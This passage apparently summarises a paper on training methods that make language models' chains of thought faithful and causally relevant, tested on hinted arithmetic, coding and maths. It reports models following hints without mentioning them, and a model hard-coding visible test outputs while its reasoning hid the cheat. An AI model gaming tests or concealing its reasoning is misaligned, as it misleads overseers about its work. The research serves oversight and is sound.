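- The gradient mask lets the answer tokens attend to the prompt but prevents the update from strengthening that connection.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, which makes the direct path less dependable.

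In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems with a remark that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number. The guess was right 75 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

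Mentioning a hint is not the same as using the text that mentions it, so Jia and colleagues changed the number either in the prompt or in the chain of thought and measured how far the answer distribution moved each time. They combined the two shifts into

$$\frac{|KL_{\text{chain}}| - |KL_{\text{prompt}}|}{|KL_{\text{chain}}| + |KL_{\text{prompt}}|},$$

which is positive if the chain has more influence and negative if the prompt does. Ordinary training pushed this value increasingly below zero. With CoT Gradient and the two masks it stayed near or above zero, while FACT helped less consistently. This is the best evidence in the paper for causal reliance, since it comes from editing the text.

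The second experiment gave Gemma models faulty programs and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass almost all of them, often by listing the test inputs with their expected outputs, but it passed only about 32 percent of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed this trick and described generic debugging instead. The chain of thought revealed the trick much more often with CoT Gradient, FACT or the update mask, but not with the gradient mask, and none of the methods stopped the cheating.

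The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a situation absent from training. Qwen2.5-7B learned competition mathematics without hints, then received wrong hints at test time. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. But ordinary training made the model less likely to mention a hint it had followed, while the model trained with CoT Gradient mentioned the hint in about 90 percent of the chains where it followed one. The two masks required too much compute to run at this scale.

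Jia and colleagues also propose a general measure that needs no hints. It calculates how sensitive the answer is to each token and reports the chain of thought's share of that sensitivity. The measure ranked two models in the expected order, but a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time. Because the measure adds up sensitivity over all tokens, a longer chain could also raise the score even if the answer didn't depend more strongly on any step. Jia and colleagues describe such measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

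These methods encourage a model to use the text it writes, but they do not make that text correct. In the arithmetic task, a chain of thought could repeat the professor's guess and adopt it without any calculation. The answer would then depend on the chain, and a reader could see the hint, but no valid step would support the result. None of the three experiments used training traces whose steps had been checked by a program, so it remains unknown whether the same changes would make a maze model follow its own search.
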